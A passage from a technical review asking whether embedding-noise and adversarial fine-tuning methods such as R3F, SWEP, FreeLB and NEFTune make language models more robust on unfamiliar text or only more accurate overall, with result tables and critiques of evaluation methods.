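R3F, the consistency loss with sampled noise, produced larger gains. Aghajanyan and colleagues added it when fine-tuning BART, a pre-trained model that writes text. ROUGE-1 rose from 44.16 to 44.38 on articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, from 39.29 to 40.45 on Gigaword, and from 24.19 to 30.31 on Reddit posts. They trained and tested on the same source each time, so all three results are in-domain.

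The evidence for grammar correction is also only in-domain. On the main test set, Takase and Kiyono's ordinary model scored 64.74, adversarial training 65.90, and similar-word replacement with word dropout 65.97, averaged over five seeds. On a second test set, every method beat the ordinary model by 0.6 to 0.7 points.

### Names that mislead

An entity recognizer finds the names in a text and labels each one as a person, a place or an organization. Some names are easy to mislabel. For example, Gonzales is a city in Louisiana, but recognizers label it as a person even in a sentence describing it as a small city.

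Ghaddar, Langlais and colleagues (2021), in *Context-aware Adversarial Training for Name Regularity Bias in Named Entity Recognition*, built a challenge set called NRB from 5,275 Wikipedia sentences in which a popular recognizer was confidently wrong about a name but a simple program that saw only the surrounding words was right. A control set has the same names in their usual sense, such as Obama the president rather than the Japanese city. BERT-large, trained on news, reached an F1 of 98.6 on the control set and 75.6 on NRB, so its errors come from the names and not from the move from news to Wikipedia.

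Their remedy adds noise only to names. The program stores one vector for each confusion, such as "place mistaken for person". In each pass through the data, it picks about 80% of the names that have at least three ordinary words before or after them, chooses a wrong type at random for each, and adds the matching vector to the name's embeddings. A small extra output layer learns to predict the wrong type, and training adjusts the vectors to help it. The vectors thus come to look like evidence for the wrong type, and BERT has to use the surrounding words to find the right one.

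The noise that Ghaddar and colleagues call adversarial is closer to learned perturbation, because their method does not search for the vector that raises BERT's loss most or limit the vector's length. The method also does the opposite of SWEP, whose generator added the least noise to names that looked like possible answers. A name is often the answer in question answering, but in entity recognition the model can use it as a shortcut.

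They compared the noise with two simpler methods. One adds copies of training sentences with the name masked, and the other freezes the lower half of BERT to preserve what it learned in pre-training. The table gives F1 scores.

| Training of BERT-large | News (in-domain) | NRB | Control set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.8 | 75.6 | 98.6 |
| Masked names | 92.9 | 82.9 | 98.4 |
| Lower half frozen | 92.7 | 83.1 | 98.4 |
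| Noise on names | 92.7 | 86.1 | 98.3 |
| All three | 92.8 | 89.7 | 97.9 |

The noise raised the NRB score by 10.5 points and hardly changed the in-domain score. This is one of the largest gains from embedding perturbation on any challenge set. Training on a news-heavy collection four times as large left the ordinary NRB score at 75.4, so the bias does not seem to come from a shortage of data. The noise raised that score to 85.8. In a harsher test, Ghaddar and colleagues shuffled all the names in the in-domain test set regardless of type. F1 was 25.5 with ordinary training and 32.0 with the noise.

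The gains were smaller in other languages. Ghaddar and colleagues machine-translated NRB into seven languages and kept the settings they had chosen for English. For BERT-base, the noise raised scores by between 1.8 points (Finnish and Danish) and 5.9 points (Afrikaans).

The experiments did not include random noise on the names, so it is unclear whether the vectors have to be learned. Masking alone gave 7.3 of the 10.5 points gained with the smaller training set, but only 1.9 of 10.4 with the larger one. The program adds the "place mistaken for person" vector only to real places, so BERT could learn to infer the right type from the noise instead of the context. The gains on NRB, which has no such noise, suggest that it mostly did not.

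More recent work on entity recognition adds little about unfamiliar input. *Instruction Finetuning DeepSeek-R1-8B Model Using LoRA and NEFTune* (2026) combines uniform embedding noise with LoRA to find companies, dates and sums of money in financial text. Its test set is in-domain, with only about 170 sentences drawn from the same collection of 1,693 as the training sentences.

### Training in English, testing in other languages

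The argument for smoothness fits a change of language better than a change of topic, even though a model trained on English examples and tested in Korean faces a large shift. A translated sentence has the same meaning and label, and multilingual models give similar vectors to words such as "this" and the French "ceci". If the vectors in a French sentence are slightly displaced versions of those in an English one, a classifier that tolerates small displacements should handle the French sentence better.

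In *Improving Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Transfer Learning via Robust Training*, Huang, Ahmad and colleagues (2021) trained multilingual BERT on English only, for paraphrase detection (PAWS-X) and natural language inference (XNLI). They compared adversarial perturbations, uniform random noise, and extra training examples with synonyms in place of the original words. Their formulas add the noise to the encoder's output vectors, although they also mention input embeddings in the text. The table gives accuracy averaged over ten random seeds, and the columns for other languages are also averaged over those languages.

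| Training | PAWS-X, English | PAWS-X, 6 other languages | XNLI, English | XNLI, 14 other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.7 | 81.7 | 82.3 | 64.8 |
| Adversarial | 93.7 | 82.4 | 81.9 | 64.9 |
| Random noise | 94.5 | 84.1 | 82.6 | 64.8 |
| Synonyms | 93.5 | 84.1 | 81.0 | 66.6 |

On PAWS-X, random noise gained 2.4 points in the other languages and 0.8 in English, so most of the benefit was specific to the change of language. Adversarial training gained only 0.8 points in the other languages. Huang and colleagues argue, much as Cheng and colleagues did for new domains, that differences between languages are not designed to fool the model, so training for the average displacement works better than training for the worst one.

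On XNLI, neither kind of noise helped on average. Using synonyms raised accuracy by 1.7 points in the other languages but lowered it by 1.3 in English, so the gain can't come from a general rise in accuracy. Huang and colleagues suspect that the region a model should tolerate is stretched between a word's neighbours, rather than a ball around the word, and that synonyms trace this region better than noise does.

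Random noise and synonyms both helped more when the two sentences in a pair were in different languages. Huang and colleagues also tried swapping neighbouring words to imitate differences in word order. This raised accuracy on PAWS-X by 2.5 points in Korean but lowered it by 0.5 in Spanish, and the average barely changed.

The only clear OOD test of R3F is also on XNLI, where it slightly raised a larger multilingual model's average accuracy. That gain is less impressive as evidence of robustness because the noise helped about the same amount whether or not the language was new. R3F gained 0.3 points in English and 0.4 in the other fourteen languages, and R4F gained 0.5 in both.

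Scores on Swahili fell with noise in both studies. They dropped 1.3 points with R3F, 1.6 with Huang and colleagues' random noise and 1.2 with their adversarial training, but rose 1.1 with synonyms.

### New kinds of text for a model that looks things up

*Retro-li* comes closer to an ordinary test of domain shift. Researchers at IBM and ETH Zürich built a small language model on GPT-2 that retrieves passages similar to its input and uses them to predict the next words. They trained it on Wikipedia, adding Gaussian noise to the embeddings of the retrieved passages. They then tested it on seven other text collections without further training, letting it retrieve passages from each new collection.

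The measure is perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. Lower is better, and a perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

| Test text | No retrieval | Retrieval | Retrieval, trained with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia (in-domain) | 20.62 | 19.60 | 19.60 |
| BBC news | 130.31 | 127.82 | 127.73 |
| Reuters news from 1987 | 168.91 | 154.73 | 153.16 |
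| Letters of the US founders | 266.85 | 260.63 | 258.27 |
| CNN and Daily Mail news | 171.56 | 167.21 | 166.25 |
| Commercial contracts | 329.98 | 316.48 | 314.28 |
| Web pages linked on Reddit | 312.15 | 299.81 | 297.08 |
| Mixed web text and code | 489.46 | 475.23 | 472.87 |

The noise made no difference on Wikipedia and lowered perplexity on all seven new collections, by 0.1% to 1.0%. This pattern is consistent with improved robustness, but each difference is smaller than the standard deviation across the six random seeds. The agreement across the seven collections adds little evidence, because the same trained models produced all the results.

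The benefit also depended on the type and amount of noise. Gaussian noise with twice the standard deviation did worse than no noise on six of the seven collections, and NEFTune-style uniform noise did better than no noise on only one, by less than 0.2%. When the researchers withheld the retrieved passages at test time, the Gaussian noise helped more, lowering perplexity on the founders' letters from 265.53 to 260.16. The noise therefore seems to work as a general regulariser rather than by teaching the model to use passages from a new domain.

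Training on the new domain had a far larger effect. Two passes over 84,000 tokens of BBC news cut the perplexity of the model without retrieval from 143.0 to 57.8. The model with retrieval and noise started lower, at 135.6, but never got below 65.3.

### Renamed variables in program code

A programmer can rename a variable throughout a program without changing what the program does, but changing a keyword such as "while" usually breaks it. Li, Wu and Zhao (2022), in *Semantic-Preserving Adversarial Code Comprehension*, therefore adapted FreeLB to perturb only the names of variables, functions and classes. Their method applies the same perturbation to every occurrence of a name in a program.

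One study trained GraphCodeBERT, a BERT-like model for code, to detect security flaws in functions from four open-source C projects, then attacked it with ALERT, a program that searches for new variable names that change the model's answer.

| Training | Accuracy | ALERT success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 64.06 | 76.95 |
| Rewritten copies of the code | 63.47 | 75.91 |
| Random noise, all tokens | 64.41 | 74.75 |
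| Adversarial, all tokens | 64.45 | 73.53 |
| Random noise, names only | 65.08 | 69.54 |
| Adversarial, names only | 66.12 | 65.89 |

Random noise on the names alone beat adversarial noise on all tokens in both columns, so choosing which tokens to perturb mattered more here than finding the worst direction for the noise. The accuracy figures are less certain than the attack results, since one percentage point is only 27 test functions. With CodeBERT, a related model, adversarial noise on all tokens gave slightly higher accuracy than random noise on names (64.85% against 64.57%).

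The targeted noise also helped in code search, where the model must find the function that matches a description. The score is the average of one divided by the rank of the right function, multiplied by 100. When Li and colleagues rewrote the functions without changing their behaviour, CodeBERT's score fell by 5.5 points with ordinary training, 4.8 with adversarial training on all tokens and 1.9 with adversarial training on names. These tests all involve changes that the noise was meant to imitate, and none measures how the models do on code from new projects.

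Work on larger code models in 2026 has mostly altered the text itself rather than its embeddings. *Noisy Test-Time Reinforcement Learning for Code LLMs* (2026) added errors to the characters, words and paragraphs of programming tasks. All six open models it tested, with up to 235 billion parameters, solved fewer tasks. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, both released in 2025, also lost accuracy under most kinds of noise. The paper proposes reinforcement learning at test time as a remedy. *Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models for Code Tasks* (2026) fine-tuned a model of one billion parameters on damaged task descriptions. Across three kinds of character error, the steadiest version solved only 16.3% to 18.1% of problems on the first try.

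Similarly, Tao and colleagues instruction-tuned models to give the normal answer to prompts with wrong letters. Accuracy rose on damaged prompts and stayed within a point of the baseline on clean ones. In sorting news by topic, accuracy improved only when the damage was heavy enough to change the model's answers. They also tried to repair an already trained model by fine-tuning its last four layers on pairs of clean and misspelled text, but its accuracy on other tasks fell to almost zero.

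## Is the gain robustness, or only higher accuracy?

A model that answers more Wikipedia questions correctly usually answers more Reddit questions correctly too. If embedding noise raises both scores, it may have made the model better at question answering in general without making it less sensitive to a change of source. To tell whether robustness also improved, we need to know how much OOD accuracy normally rises when in-domain accuracy rises.

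### One line for a hundred models

*The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models* (Miller, Krauth and colleagues, 2020) introduced the four test sets on which Lee and colleagues later tested SWEP, with questions about passages from Wikipedia, the New York Times, Reddit and Amazon. Miller and colleagues repeated SQuAD's procedure, with nearly the same instructions and pay for question writers, and changed only the source of the passages. They ran more than 100 models from SQuAD's public leaderboard on all four sets.

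For each test set, they plotted every model's F1 on the new questions against its F1 on SQuAD. The points lay close to a straight line. The R² in the table measures how well the line fits, where 1 is a perfect fit.

| Test set | Average drop from SQuAD, models | Drop, humans | Slope of the line | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Wikipedia | 1.5 | 2.7 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| New York Times | 3.8 | 0.1 | 1.02 | 0.97 |
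| Reddit | 14.0 | 2.9 | 1.19 | 0.90 |
| Amazon | 17.4 | 3.0 | 1.36 | 0.89 |

A slope of 1.36 means that a model scoring one point higher than another on SQuAD typically scores 1.36 points higher on Amazon. A training method that adds one point on SQuAD and 1.36 on Amazon therefore improves Amazon accuracy only as much as its SQuAD gain would predict.

The researchers produced the human scores by answering about 1,000 questions from each set themselves. They scored only 3 points lower on Amazon, so the questions themselves are not much harder, and a more robust model would have plenty of room to improve.

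### Measuring the distance from the line

Effective robustness is the part of a model's OOD score that the line does not predict:

effective robustness = OOD score − OOD score predicted from the in-domain score

Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models*, applied this measure to more than 350 models with 11 million to 175 billion parameters. They used SQuAD as the in-domain test and averaged F1 over 15 other question-answering datasets, including BioASQ. They fitted the line to models trained with ordinary full fine-tuning, so those models have an effective robustness of about zero as a group.

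They drew both axes on a logit scale, which replaces a score *p* between 0 and 1 with ln(p / (1 − p)). On an ordinary scale, a gain from 95% to 96% covers the same distance as a gain from 55% to 56%, although the first removes a fifth of the remaining errors and the second about a fiftieth. The logit scale stretches the top of the range to account for this, and the plotted points then lie closer to a straight line.

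Three models from Miller and colleagues show how the calculation works. The older model BiDAF scored 77.2 on SQuAD and 56.2 on Amazon, and BERT-large scored 92.7 and 80.8. A line through these two points on the logit scale predicts 68.5 on Amazon for a third model that scored 85.9 on SQuAD. That model scored 69.2, so its effective robustness is 0.7. On the ordinary scale, a line through the same points predicts 70.0, and the effective robustness becomes −0.8. A real fit uses many models, but this example shows that the choice of scale can change the sign of an effect smaller than one point.

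High effective robustness also does not guarantee a high OOD score. Awadalla and colleagues found that models prompted without any fine-tuning had high effective robustness. But the best fully fine-tuned model scored about as high on the 15 new datasets as the best prompted one, because it was more than ten points better on SQuAD. Fine-tuning seems to reduce the robustness that comes from pre-training. When the researchers increased the number of training examples for GPT models from 16 to 1,024, accuracy on SQuAD rose and effective robustness fell.

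### SWEP's gain after the subtraction

Lee and colleagues did not fit a line, but their F1 scores allow a rough version of the test. The first three columns of numbers below give SWEP's gain on SQuAD over ordinary training, its average gain on the five other sources, and the difference. The last three cover only the four sets that Miller and colleagues built, and compare SWEP's average gain there with the gain that the slopes above predict from its improvement on SQuAD. None of these differences appears in the SWEP paper.

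| Model | SQuAD | Five new sources | Difference | Four sets, actual | Four sets, predicted | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 0.81 | 1.31 | 0.50 | 1.15 | 0.91 | 0.24 |
| ELECTRA-small | 0.94 | 1.44 | 0.50 | 1.45 | 1.06 | 0.39 |
| T5-small | 0.01 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.21 | 0.01 | 0.20 |

BERT and ELECTRA gain about two thirds as much on SQuAD as they do on new sources. Subtracting the SQuAD gain leaves about half a point for each model. Adjusting for the slopes leaves between 0.2 and 0.4 points on the four sets.

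Even that may be too much. The logit line from the example above is steeper than 1.36 at BERT-base's score. It predicts that BERT's gain on SQuAD should bring 1.36 points on Amazon, and SWEP gained 1.46. BERT lost more on Amazon than on any other test set except BioASQ, so Amazon is a reasonable place to look for robustness, and SWEP's effective robustness there is about 0.1 points.

T5-small is the most interesting case because its score on SQuAD did not change, so higher in-domain accuracy cannot explain its gains on other datasets. But those gains came almost entirely from BioASQ and the New York Times. If the model had become more robust, it should also have improved on Reddit and Amazon, where scores drop far more than on the New York Times.

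The scores also come from single runs. If the standard deviation of F1 between runs on BioASQ were the 1.4 points that Sultan and colleagues measured, the difference between two runs would have a standard deviation of 2.0 points, and this variation on BioASQ alone could shift a five-source average by 0.4. The actual variation is probably smaller, but a half-point effect is still too close to the variation between runs to count as established.

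The other methods in the SWEP paper give a further reason for doubt. For BERT, the same subtraction leaves 0.50 points for the adversarial baseline, 0.45 for word dropout, 0.44 for Gaussian dropout and 0.41 for fixed noise, all close to SWEP's 0.50. Word dropout's 0.45 comes almost entirely from lowering F1 on SQuAD by 0.41, since it hardly changed the average on new sources. Noise of almost any kind may make BERT slightly more robust. It is also possible that the one ordinary run scored low on the new sources by chance, which would raise every difference, since each is measured against that run.

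The ELECTRA-small results are inconclusive. The subtraction leaves 0.77 for the adversarial baseline, 0.50 for SWEP and −0.09 for fixed noise. SWEP's learned generator does raise scores, but by this measure Lee and colleagues have no clear evidence that it adds more robustness than simpler noise does.

### Independent tests of FreeLB and R3F

Awadalla and colleagues' 350 models included BERT-like models fine-tuned on SQuAD with two perturbation methods, FreeLB, the adversarial method that trains on every step of its search, and R3F, the consistency loss with sampled noise. Neither method moved models noticeably above the line that predicts out-of-distribution performance from in-distribution performance.

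The result is informative because it covers 15 shifts and comes from researchers with no stake in either method. However, they used only one setting for each method. R3F used noise with a standard deviation of 0.00001, which may be too small to have any effect of its own. FreeLB used a perturbation limit of 0.6, at the high end of the usual range, and a learning rate six times lower than in ordinary fine-tuning. The test makes a gain of several points unlikely, but a gain of half a point, like SWEP's, would not have been noticeable because the F1 scores in the plots span tens of points.

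They also fine-tuned RoBERTa-large six times, with different data orders and starting weights for the answer layer, to check how much chance matters. The six runs had nearly the same average effective robustness. This supports using single runs to find broad patterns across hundreds of models, but a spread that looks negligible on a plot of that many models could still be as large as the differences between perturbation methods.

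Yuan and colleagues ran the broadest comparison. Their benchmark, BOSS, has five tasks, each with one training dataset and three OOD test sets. They chose test sets that differ clearly from the training data and cause a large drop in performance. For example, they rejected a hate speech dataset on which an ordinary model still scored above 80%. They also left out the "mismatched" part of MNLI because it is too similar to the matched part, though it is the closest test to a new domain in the work on RAPT.

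The study compared FreeLB and four other methods with ordinary fine-tuning. The others were random word edits, two changes to the loss, and an ensemble that gives less weight to examples that are easy for a weak model. The study used T5 for four tasks and DeBERTa for entity recognition. The table shows FreeLB's change in score on each set.

| Task | In-domain | OOD test sets |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | +0.45 | DynaSent +0.56, SemEval −2.02, SST +1.50 |
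| Toxic comments | −1.52 | AdvCivil +6.08, Implicit Hate −1.55, ToxiGen −0.85 |
| Inference | +0.43 | ANLI −0.06, ContractNLI +3.88, WANLI +0.26 |
| Entity recognition | +0.19 | CoNLL −2.44, E-NER +2.83, WNUT +2.32 |
| Question answering | +0.37 | AdvQA −0.12, NewsQA +1.26, SearchQA +2.10 |

FreeLB raised the score on nine of the fifteen OOD sets and lowered it on six. It was the best of the five methods and the only one to help on more than half of the datasets. Its average OOD score rose by 0.9 points, while its average in-domain score did not change. Taken at face value, this is a small gain in robustness and not just in accuracy. Yuan and colleagues still concluded that no method offered a significant improvement.

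Almost half of the total gain comes from AdvCivil, a set of toxic comments with typing errors and distracting sentences added. Without it, the average gain is 0.55 points. Unusually, models with higher in-domain accuracy do worse on AdvCivil, so a method that made the model slightly worse at the original task would be expected to improve there. FreeLB fits this trend, losing 1.5 points in-domain and gaining 6.1 on AdvCivil. That gain may also be chance, because the same preprint reports two different AdvCivil scores for ordinary fine-tuning, 57.5 and 50.7.

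The model's size is also unclear. The preprint lists T5-base for this comparison, but the scores for ordinary training are identical to those it lists elsewhere for T5-large. If FreeLB was run on T5-base, the table understates FreeLB's benefit.

A larger model helped more than FreeLB did. On the twelve OOD sets outside entity recognition, Yuan and colleagues' fine-tuned T5-3B, which has 3 billion parameters, scored an average of 2.8 points higher than the smaller T5, compared with a gain of 0.9 for FreeLB. In Cheng and colleagues' domain-shift test, BERT-large with ordinary training also beat every BERT-base method on average. Awadalla and colleagues found little relationship between model size and effective robustness, so larger models probably do better on new domains mainly by doing better everywhere. That is just as good for someone who only wants more correct answers on unfamiliar text.

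*SAFT* (2024) does better on BOSS without using noise, by fine-tuning only a small share of a model's weights. With T5-large, T5-3B and DeBERTa-large, it consistently beat ordinary fine-tuning on the OOD sets. Ordinary fine-tuning usually had the best or second-best in-domain score, so SAFT's OOD gains did not come from higher in-domain accuracy. Limiting how much of the model can change may preserve some of the robustness from pre-training. That cannot be the whole explanation, because Awadalla and colleagues found no noticeable benefit from LoRA and adapters, which also change few weights.

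### When the points do not form a line

Effective robustness assumes that in-domain accuracy predicts OOD accuracy in a regular way. *GLUE-X* (2022), an earlier benchmark with 15 OOD test sets, found significant drops for all 21 pre-trained models it covered, but a drop alone does not show the shape of the relationship. Yuan and colleagues found that the shape depends on the task.

In question answering, OOD scores rose slowly with in-domain scores up to a turning point, then much faster. Yuan and colleagues suggest that models learn shortcuts first and the real task later. Awadalla and colleagues saw a similar pattern on DROP, whose questions often require arithmetic. Scores there rose rapidly once F1 on SQuAD passed about 70.

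In natural language inference, OOD scores mostly fell and then rose as models improved on MNLI. Yuan and colleagues think that models of medium ability become good at a distracting task, such as detecting shared words, and that only better models learn to ignore it.

These shapes affect how we should read small gains. Past the bend, one extra point in-domain might come with three or four points on a new dataset without any change in robustness, and a single straight line fitted to all models would count most of that as effective robustness. Near the bottom of the V, a small in-domain improvement could help or hurt. This makes the largest gains in Cheng and colleagues' comparison hard to interpret. They came from adversarial search on HANS and brought BERT-base almost level with ordinarily trained BERT-large. Without scores from many other models, we cannot tell whether the search removed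 the shortcut or gave BERT-base some of what makes a larger model better at the task.

### Does robustness to attacks come with robustness to new domains?

Results on word-substitution attacks would be evidence about new domains if robustness to one brought robustness to the other. Gokhale and colleagues tested whether it does for methods that change the training data or correct for its biases. They trained RoBERTa on SNLI, an inference dataset of image captions, and BERT on questions that people had typed into Google. They measured accuracy on in-domain examples, OOD examples, and test examples with automatic changes to characters and words.

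In the table, "extra datasets" means adding MNLI for inference and five more datasets for question answering. "Word edits" means adding randomly edited copies of the training text, or automatically changing only the questions. "Debiasing" means training the model to discount known shortcuts, and "filtering" means keeping the hardest 10% of the examples. The numbers are changes in percentage points.

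| Method | Inference: in-domain | Inference: OOD | Inference: altered text | Questions: in-domain | Questions: OOD | Questions: altered text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra datasets | −1.8 | +1.6 | +0.4 | +1.3 | +9.8 | +1.4 |
| Word edits | −2.4 | +1.4 | +0.3 | +0.1 | −0.6 | +1.0 |
| Debiasing | −7.8 | +1.6 | +0.4 | +0.8 | +1.4 | +1.0 |
| Filtering | −27.0 | +4.0 | −15.4 | −14.2 | −11.5 | −12.2 |

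Extra datasets and debiasing improved robustness to both altered text and new domains on both tasks, although the gains on altered text were small. Word edits, the method here most similar to embedding noise, made question answering more robust to altered text but slightly worse on new domains.

Effective robustness can be high even for a model that few people would want to use. With filtering at inference, the model lost 27 points in-domain and gained 4 on the OOD sets, which would put it far above almost any rising trend line of OOD against in-domain scores. Reports of effective robustness therefore need to include the in-domain and OOD scores too.

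Gokhale and colleagues conclude that adversarial robustness correlates positively with OOD accuracy, but they measured the correlation only on images of handwritten digits, with models trained on 10% to 100% of the data. More data improves both scores, so the two would rise together even if neither affected the other. Their data-filtering result on natural language inference is a direct counterexample to the correlation.

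In their survey of OOD evaluation, Li and colleagues explain why robustness to attacks might differ from robustness to a new genre. Gradient-based attacks tend to change features that predict the answer only in the training data, whereas a new genre can also change the features that matter. This fits the results on BERT, where adversarial search helped most on challenge sets.

Evidence from larger models is thin. Yang and colleagues compared models' accuracy on altered prompts and attacked versions of standard language tasks with their accuracy on small datasets that they assumed were new to the models, and found mixed correlations. To save computation, they used only 300 of about 1,200 suitable product reviews. At 80% accuracy on 300 examples, the standard error is 2.3 percentage points, which makes it hard to compare models that perform similarly.

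*OODRobustBench* (2024), a benchmark of image classifiers, measured how well robustness to attacks holds up when the data shifts. According to the survey *Robustness in Large Language Models*, accuracy under attack fell significantly on shifted data, but accuracy under attack on the original data predicted it closely and linearly. Robustness to attacks therefore seems to follow its own trend. This doesn't show whether robustness to attacks improves ordinary accuracy on new data, which is the question for embedding noise.

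Yuan and colleagues also point out that the pre-training data of large models may have included public test sets. They think the only distribution shift we can confirm for these models is a shift in time, where the test data is newer than the pre-training data.

### What a fair test needs

A test that could separate robustness from accuracy would meet these conditions:

1. It trains every method several times with different random seeds, including ordinary fine-tuning, and reports the spread. SWEP's half-point excess rests on one ordinary run per model.
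2. It chooses all settings without looking at the OOD test sets. *SAFT*, for example, tried several shares of trainable weights and presents the best OOD scores, which may overstate what a user could achieve without those test sets.
3. It varies the noise size from too small to matter to clearly harmful. A failure at a single setting, such as R3F's 0.00001, could be a failure of the setting.
4. It includes a larger model with ordinary training, and reports training time for each method. It also gives the ordinary baseline as many training steps as the perturbed model had, so that extra computation does not pass for an effect of noise.
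5. It covers new domains, challenge sets and attacks, and reports each separately. An average over all three would have hidden the losses from filtering.
6. It plots the results against many ordinarily trained models, so that a reader can see both the trend and its bends. Small gains also need a check on more than one scale.

Awadalla and colleagues come closest to meeting the last condition, with hundreds of models and 15 shifts, but they used only one noise setting and did not test challenge sets or attacks. Cohen and colleagues met the first condition with 20 seeds, but for only one change of genre.

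## What does embedding noise do when large language models are instruction-tuned?

Embedding noise makes instruction-tuned models write much longer answers, and automatic judges strongly prefer those answers. The noise hardly changes scores on tests of knowledge and reasoning, and few studies have measured whether it helps with prompts unlike the tuning data.

Most of the evidence concerns NEFTune, the uniform-noise method of Jain and colleagues. They tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on four datasets. Alpaca contains instructions and answers that an OpenAI model, Text-Davinci-003, generated from a few seed tasks. Evol-Instruct contains 70,000 harder instructions that ChatGPT developed from Alpaca's. ShareGPT consists of 70,000 conversations that ChatGPT users volunteered. OpenPlatypus consists of 25,000 questions on science and logic, mostly written by people.

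Their main test was AlpacaEval, a set of 805 prompts from several sources. The tuned model and Text-Davinci-003 both answer every prompt, and GPT-4 picks the better answer. The win rate is the share of prompts on which GPT-4 picks the tuned model's answer, so a model as good as Text-Davinci-003 would score about 50%. The table also gives the average answer length in characters.

| Tuning data | Win rate, ordinary | Win rate, NEFTune | Length in tuning data | Length, ordinary | Length, NEFTune |
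|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 29.79 | 64.69 | 270 | 375 | 1,062 |
| Evol-Instruct | 70.34 | 79.60 | 1,356 | 864 | 1,404 |
| ShareGPT | 68.74 | 76.28 | 1,277 | 1,011 | 1,497 |
| OpenPlatypus | 62.00 | 70.61 | 649 | 1,101 | 1,694 |

The method became famous for its 35-point gain on Alpaca, but the gains on the other datasets were 8 to 9 points. Larger models also improved, with the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 rising from 75.03% to 88.81% when tuned on Evol-Instruct. Llama 2 Chat, which Meta had already refined with human feedback, scored 74.44% after further tuning without noise and 81.74% with it.

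The measured gain depends on the judge. On Alpaca it was 35 points with GPT-4 as the judge and 14 with ChatGPT, and on ShareGPT it was 7.5 points with GPT-4 and 0.7 with ChatGPT. Jain and colleagues also compared 140 pairs of answers themselves. They preferred the NEFTune model in 88 cases and the ordinary one in 30, and called 22 a draw, which gives NEFTune 74.6% of the decided pairs. GPT-4 also preferred NEFTune, but by a wider margin, giving it 92.8%.

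FreeLB, the adversarial alternative, did worse than NEFTune, even though Jain and colleagues had adjusted its settings and its search takes several passes per training step. On Llama 1 tuned with Evol-Instruct, with ChatGPT as the judge, the win rate was 62.30% for ordinary tuning, 63.48% for FreeLB and 67.45% for NEFTune.

Noise barely changed scores on the Open LLM Leaderboard's multiple-choice tests of knowledge and reasoning. In the scores Yadav reprints for Llama 2 tuned on Alpaca, noise changed ARC (science questions) from 56.4 to 56.1, HellaSwag (everyday situations) from 80.0 to 80.1 and MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) from 47.9 to 47.7. With OpenPlatypus as the tuning data, noise raised ARC by 1.2 points and MMLU by 1.4.

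### How much of the gain is length?

Human and automatic judges tend to prefer longer answers, so Jain and colleagues tried to make an ordinary model, Llama 1 tuned on Alpaca, write more. In one version, they asked for a long and comprehensive response. In another, they blocked the token that ends an answer until the model had written 250 tokens.

| Llama 1 tuned on Alpaca | Win rate (GPT-4) | Length |
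|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 32.36 | 375 |
| Ordinary, end blocked for 250 tokens | 38.58 | 1,111 |
| Ordinary, asked for a long answer | 48.01 | 621 |
| NEFTune | 61.99 | 1,058 |

Jain and colleagues conclude that length alone cannot explain the gain. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because neither control produced good answers as long as NEFTune's. Asking the model for longer answers recovered about half of the gain, but those answers were only 59% as long as NEFTune's. Preventing the model from ending its answers produced the full length, but it forced the model to keep writing after it had finished, so the extra text was probably filler.

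Comparing noise settings gives better evidence. For Llama 2 on Alpaca, NEFTune with α = 15 produced answers of 820 characters and won 61.86% of comparisons judged by ChatGPT. Gaussian noise that was not rescaled produced answers of 1,371 characters and won 60.93%, so beyond some point extra length did not raise the win rate. The longer answers were not padded with repetition, as the share of repeated word pairs in the first 50 words rose only from 1.49% to 1.72%.

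It is less clear why noise lengthens answers. Jain and colleagues think that a model tuned with noise fits the format and wording of its tuning data less closely and keeps more of its pre-trained behavior. This explanation fits the results on Alpaca, where the model tuned without noise imitated the data's short answers and the one tuned with noise wrote answers four times as long as those in the data. It fits Evol-Instruct less well, because the model tuned without noise wrote much shorter answers than those in its tuning data, and noise brought the length back to almost exactly the data's average.

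### Evidence of less memorization

The loss measurements on Alpaca and Evol-Instruct suggested that noise reduces memorization. Jain and colleagues also had the models trained with and without noise answer prompts from the training set, then compared their answers with the training answers. The model trained with noise had clearly less overlap with the training answers in BLEU and in ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share.

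Answer length distorts this comparison because BLEU measures the share of an answer's word sequences that occur in the reference. If a model reproduced a 270-character training answer word for word and then added 800 characters, only about a quarter of its text would match. Lower overlap therefore doesn't prove less memorization. The loss is better evidence because the length of the models' answers cannot affect it.

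When the researchers froze the embedding table during tuning, NEFTune still reached a win rate of 61.06%, compared with 62.55% when all weights were trained. So the noise mainly affects the layers above the table, unlike the adversarial training of Miyato and colleagues, which moved the embeddings of "good" and "bad" apart.

The gains were also smaller with QLoRA, a form of LoRA that stores the model's fixed weights in 4 bits. The best noise setting added 2 to 10 points, depending on the model and dataset, and only 2 for the 30-billion-parameter Llama 1. Jain and colleagues suspect that the rounding to 4 bits or the number of passes through the data is the reason. The model may also memorize little when training changes few weights in a single pass, so noise has less memorization to prevent.

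### Is AlpacaEval a test on unfamiliar prompts?

AlpacaEval's prompts come from different collections than the four tuning sets, so they probably count as out-of-distribution by Seegmiller and Preum's definition. But nobody held back part of Alpaca or ShareGPT and ran the same comparison on it, so the scores can't distinguish a general improvement in the answers from an improvement specific to unfamiliar prompts. The loss on Evol-Instruct comes closer to testing out-of-distribution robustness, but Evol-Instruct was derived from Alpaca and the improvement was slight.

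The test is also peculiar when the tuning data is Alpaca, because Text-Davinci-003 wrote the Alpaca answers and is also the opponent. A model that learned Alpaca perfectly would answer like its opponent and could hardly win more than half of the comparisons. Anything that weakens the imitation and lets the model write the fuller answers that GPT-4 rates higher raises the win rate. This may partly explain why the gain on Alpaca was about four times as large as on the other datasets.

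### Adding and subtracting the same noise

Yadav introduced SymNoise, which trains on two copies of each text with opposite noise. It is a substitute for penalizing curvature directly, which takes more computation. With GPT-4 as the judge, Llama 2 tuned on Alpaca had a win rate of 69.04% with SymNoise and 64.69% with NEFTune. On the other three datasets, SymNoise was ahead by 1.6 to 2.4 points. At a win rate of 70%, 805 prompts give a standard error of 1.6 points, so a single lead of that size is weak evidence. But SymNoise also beat NEFTune by 0.4 to 2.4 points in all twelve combinations of three models and four datasets that ChatGPT judged, so it probably does have a small advantage.

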